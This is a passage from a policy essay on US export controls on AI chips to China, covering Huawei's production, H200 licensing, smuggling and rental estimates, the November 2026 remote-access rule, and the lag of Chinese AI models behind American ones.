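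That 1% estimate understates what China can make without foreign memory because it leaves out chips like the 950PR. If Chinese companies supply the 950PR's memory, they are already supplying enough for about 495,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei has not published plans to keep using slower memory, but it could change its plans if HBM stays scarce.

Under these plans, each Huawei chip would also remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei wants to double performance with each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon into a package. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024. Nvidia's chips would go from being about 7 times as fast as Huawei's to 17.5 times as fast in 2027. Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's density limit by stacking layers of circuits, but the first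 Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Chinese chip production is still growing fast. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and its output is nearly doubling in a year. CXMT plans to expand its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. TrendForce forecast in 2025 that imported chips would fall from 63% to 42% of China's AI server market in a year. Part of that shift came from US export restrictions, so a higher Chinese share doesn't by itself mean that Chinese factories were making more chips.

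Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls helped China's chip industry. In Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*, he says the industry is strong "because we've evacuated that market". Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips do have to use Huawei's, and in doing so they find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could eventually make Huawei's software competitive.

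The argument applies much better to the chip controls than to the equipment controls. Huawei gains customers when Nvidia's chips are banned, but the bans on lithography machines and HBM limit how many of those customers it can supply. Beijing was also subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. The controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy and improve domestic chips, but so far Huawei has had more demand than it could meet.

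The controls also don't cover some of the machines that Huawei needs next. Stacking circuits requires tools that bond one die to another, and most of these remain legal to sell to China. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding tool, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

### The H20, the H200 and the licensing rule

US policy on selling chips to China changed repeatedly. The US blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then told the company in July that it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. By then the obstacle was Chinese regulators, who banned H20 imports to promote domestic chips, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

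In December 2025 President Trump went further and approved sales of the H200 to China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and more and faster memory, so it is about 6.7 times as fast as the H20, whose sale Washington had blocked eight months earlier. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the H200's level. It also capped sales of each chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could allow up to 1 million chips.

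### How many H200s reached China

HotHardware's *From Ban To Fee* reported a forecast that Nvidia would ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips to China by the Lunar New Year, in mid-February 2026. A week after the holiday, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

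Both governments had approved much larger numbers. Tom's Hardware reported that in January Beijing gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 chips. By May Washington had approved the sale of 272,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026). But their conditions apparently conflicted. According to Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*, the American licences required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Chinese instructions were to use them only abroad.

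Beijing relented a little in July and planned to let leading AI companies buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief for companies short of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the goal. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026), but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

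Nvidia has published its revenue from H200 sales to China but not the number of chips sold. TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports that H200s brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that licensed sales to China of chips of the H200's generation came to $2.4 billion in the next quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue, and that Nvidia then stopped shipping them. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, revenue from the two quarters amounts to roughly 60,000 to 130,000 H200s.

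Delivering 100,000 H200s would provide a tenth of what IFP thought the rule could allow, and about 11% of Huawei's 2026 output in H100-equivalents. So for most of 2026, Beijing's restrictions limited H200 imports more than Washington's did. The shortfall is poor evidence that US controls reduced Chinese compute, except to the extent that earlier controls had led Beijing to avoid relying on American suppliers.

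### The argument over selling

Huang defends licensed sales as a way to keep American influence over Chinese AI, and warns that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts his position with that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Sales would also bring revenue to Nvidia and the US Treasury and keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software. But Beijing can protect Huawei's market whatever Washington does, as it showed with the H20.

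IFP argues that because Chinese factories can't meet demand, imported chips would add to China's compute rather than replace domestic ones. It estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.3 and 4.0 times, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American companies made full use of 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B300, run three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and the H200 can't calculate at 4 bits.

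Three assumptions account for most of the drop. IFP assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwell chips, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies. It calculated that a dollar buys 70% as much 8-bit training compute in an H200 cluster as in a B300 cluster, so a Chinese company could match an American cluster for about 50% more money. In some scenarios, it assumed that manufacturers would make H200s for China in place of Blackwells for American customers, which reduces the US total as well.

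The assumption about demand has proved the least accurate, because Beijing kept most of the chips out. Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of the effect under the actual rule. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 26 times Huawei's. An extra million H200s for China would reduce the ratio to about 12, while the roughly 100,000 delivered reduce it only to about 23. IFP's reasoning is sounder than its forecast, because Beijing could admit more chips at any time.

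### The MATCH and AI OVERWATCH Acts

Two bills before Congress address these failures. The MATCH Act targets gaps between American and allied equipment controls. For example, Epoch AI lists the American company Lam Research's machines for etching vertical channels through stacked chips as controlled, but lists those from Japan's Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled. The bill would give allies 150 days to align their rules with Washington's, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). ASML and other suppliers would also need American permission to service restricted machines in China. This would extend the controls to machines already installed there, which a ban on new sales does not cover.

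Factories could use the 150 days to stockpile spare parts, as Chinese firms stockpiled HBM during a gap of about the same length. Allies also object to the method. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports, citing Politico, that Germany, France and three other EU countries backed the Netherlands in opposing the bill on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

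Faisal reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. These restrictions would make a sudden reversal like the approval of the H200 harder. But Congress has long had a similar power over arms sales and has never managed to stop one with it. Congressional review would also do little to stop China from accumulating chips gradually if Congress considered each licence separately. A cap on total compute, like the one in the January rule, would limit this buildup better.

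Neither bill was law as of 4 December 2026. In July lawmakers moved to attach both to the annual defence bill, along with a bill on tracking chips. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them, but the leaders had not yet published the final text. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill.

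## Smuggling, rented computing and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies have also been able to use advanced Nvidia chips by buying ones smuggled into China, or by renting chips in data centres abroad and using them over a network, which is known as remote access. Smuggling has always been illegal under US law, but renting was generally legal until November 2026.

### Estimates of smuggling

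Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute at the time and three times the compute of all the H20s that China imported before Washington blocked them in April 2025.

The estimate averages two calculations. One starts with chips leaving legitimate trade. Epoch AI listed the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company, though the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China. The other, involving the Singaporean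 cloud company Megaspeed, comes from press reports, and Epoch AI allows that none of those chips may have reached China. Epoch AI discounted the total for such doubts, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists find between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with 25% as the middle value. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other calculation starts with dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers can look for customers fairly openly. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the estimated number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

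The two results are close, but this is only mildly reassuring because both ranges are wide and some cases appear in both sets of evidence. The detection rate matters most, and Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate is 10%, total smuggling is eight times as large as it would be at 80%.

Smuggled chips can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, a Chinese company gets only half to two-thirds as many chips for its money, so the ban raises costs even for buyers who evade it.

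The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips. That would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if they were all H100s, or 1.9 million if they were all B200s, which are about 2.5 times as fast. Smuggling during 2026 may explain some of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate.

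The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export, but Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, a price that only AI servers reach.

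The price is good evidence that AI servers were passing through these countries. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales, worth about $3 billion in 2026, could explain some but not all of the $11 billion or more in trade that SemiAnalysis finds for the year. But the public figures account for much less than 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, which would draw 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private data, including its belief that re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

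### What authorities have confirmed about Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, so it could in principle have supplied them both legally and illegally. The US Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation of the company in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) summarises. Commerce opened an inquiry into possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

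Singapore's government has confirmed it investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. The American statement refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that Commerce, which runs the list, had not done so.

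### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply when goods, software or technical information move to another country or another user. When a company rents a chip abroad, it sends data to the chip and gets results back, but the chip stays where it is. Nobody was renting chips to train large language models when BIS considered whether its rules covered this arrangement. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity in this way was not subject to its rules, and confirmed that position in 2014.

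The law treated buying chips very differently from renting them, because the October 2023 rule also covered sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Some exporters began to doubt that these sales were covered in May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). BIS settled the matter a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Throughout this period, a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to a Chinese firm that was not allowed to own them.

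Estimates of how much computing power Chinese firms rent are even less certain than those for smuggling. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. The high end is a ceiling based on the compute left over after American AI developers have rented theirs. The essay also cites a ChinaTalk estimate of about 1 million, which would increase the compute available to China by at least 80%.

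### Counting by location and by user

Renting narrows the US lead over China in computing power. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a study for IFP, estimates that the US has about 11 times as much compute as China if chips are counted by the country they are in, but about 8 times as much if they are counted by the country of the company using them. It also estimates that the top five American developers have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones.

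The difference between those ratios implies that Chinese companies rent about a quarter of the compute they use. If the United States has 11 units of compute and China has 1, Chinese firms must be using about another 0.33 to 0.38 units abroad to bring the ratio down to 8 to 1, depending on whether the American total included those chips to begin with. ChinaTalk's increase of 80% would bring the ratio down to about 6 to 1. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites an October estimate by IFP that the rented share would grow to roughly a third by the end of 2027. IFP made that estimate before the government restricted renting.

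### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. An interim final rule is in force while the agency collects comments on it. By its terms, this one took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November, although some news reports said it took effect at once. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details.

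The rule still does not treat renting out a chip as an export. It controls the supply of chips to data centres that rent to Chinese firms:

- Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.
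- Anyone who ships such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report the shipment.
- Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

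Overseas data centres that serve companies from the embargoed countries must also identify their end users. Otherwise, an exporter could often truthfully say it did not know who would use the chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s or 210 B300s. This is a low limit. With 760 H800s, DeepSeek would have needed about five months to train V3 instead of two. But the 512 H800s it used to turn V3 into R1 would have been under the limit. BIS adds up the compute in linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster between buildings. A Chinese company could still rent small amounts from several unconnected operators. Training a large model that way would be hard, but the company could use the chips to answer users' questions.

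A more worrying gap is the exemption, reported by AsiaOne, for systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The government reasons that these systems, which Morrison Foerster calls commercial recommenders, do not pose the same threat to national security. But Alibaba is a retailer, Tencent and ByteDance run social media services, and all three also develop large AI models. An inspector would have to establish what the chips were calculating as well as who was renting them.

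Chips that never leave the United States may be another gap, because the new licence requirements apply to exports and to transfers in other countries. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies could legally build data centres in America and use them from abroad.

The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. After TSMC made dies for Huawei, BIS had introduced a presumption that an advanced chip is restricted, and the new rule made that presumption harder for chip factories to overcome.

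### The first effects

Suppliers reacted before the 90 days ended. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China would have less advanced compute and that the rule would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Executives have some reason to blame Washington for delays, but also reason not to alarm shareholders.

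Reuters reported in November that Z.AI, a Chinese developer, was late with a model, and that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, expected 12 months between releases if it lost its overseas compute. The new rule can't explain much of a delay that was already apparent in the month it took effect. Moonshot's forecast is more informative because it describes what the company would do without rented chips, but Moonshot would benefit from keeping them.

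### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes the lag as "several months or more". *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months.

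These lags are much shorter than you would expect from the compute gap. At the eight-month halving time that Lin and Heim used, a tenfold gap in compute would by itself produce a lag of about 27 months.

One possible explanation is that algorithms improve faster than that. For algorithms alone to turn a tenfold gap into a nine-month lag, they would have to reduce the compute needed about 22-fold a year. That is well above most estimates, so there are probably other causes too.

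As Heim argued, a company with less compute can concentrate it on its best model. If that narrows the compute gap for a particular training run to threefold, the lag falls to about 13 months. Once an American company has shown that a method works, others can also skip many of the failed experiments it ran.

Distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to a more capable model and trains its own model on the best answers, shortens the lag further. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even at 5,000 tokens each, this would be 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is too little to replace the main training run. Distillation is more useful in the later stages, when a developer teaches a model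 to reason, write code and use tools, and good examples are expensive to produce.

### Separating the causes

American companies have also been investing far more than Chinese ones. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, or about 4.5 times as much per year. If the same ratio held across the industry, and both sides could buy the same chips at the same price, the difference in spending would account for about 17 of the 27 months in the calculation above. The export controls and all other factors would account for the rest.

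This split is very rough. Alibaba's spending is rising fast, to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The two causes are also connected, because a company that can't buy the chips it wants may decide to spend less.

The likely effect of the new rule is smaller. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, and those chips were a quarter of their compute, they would need three to four more months to reach a given level of capability, assuming the compute required halves every eight months. A company that rents half its compute would be delayed by eight months, so start-ups like Moonshot could be delayed much longer than average. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten these delays.

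This effect will be difficult to isolate in the models of 2027, because American companies are trying to block distillation at the same time. Ahmed lists both among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. The pattern of damage may help to tell them apart. A company that loses rented chips should have trouble both serving its users and training new models, and companies with many chips at home should suffer less. Blocking distillation should affect companies however many chips they have, and should mainly damage skills that models learn late in training.

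### Tracking chips, controlling services and hiring inspectors

Three proposals would deal with different parts of the problem. The Chip Security Act, the tracking bill that lawmakers want to add to the annual defence bill, targets smuggling. It would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to check their location. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur but is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds to respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur.

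The check gives only an upper limit on a chip's distance, so a slow network can make an honest owner look suspicious. If smugglers disconnect a chip, the check can show that it is missing but not where it went. Chips already in China may never receive the necessary software. Foreign customers may also worry that a chip that reports its location to an American company could do other things for the US government, and some might prefer a Chinese chip. Location checks would not prevent remote access, because a chip in Malaysia can be rented out without leaving its declared location.

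The Remote Access Security Act, a bill by the Republican congressman Michael Lawler that has passed the House, would address renting directly by extending export controls to remote access. The November rule mainly affects data centres that need new chips, so it does less to constrain an operator that already has all the chips it wants. Wiley Rein notes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without fully reversing it. A law would also be harder than a rule for a later administration to withdraw. But cloud companies would have to investigate their customers, some of whom would hide behind shell companies in other countries.

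Both measures need people to enforce them. If Epoch AI is right that about three-quarters of diverted chips go undetected, more inspectors could make a large difference. They could visit data centres, compare the chips on site with the sales records, and follow up when a chip fails a location check. In the Megaspeed case, officials had opened an inquiry by the end of 2024 but did not inspect the sites until June 2025. More staff might have shortened that delay, but would not have settled the later dispute between Treasury and Commerce over whether to blacklist the company. That dispute continued when the rule came out. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS has to enforce it.
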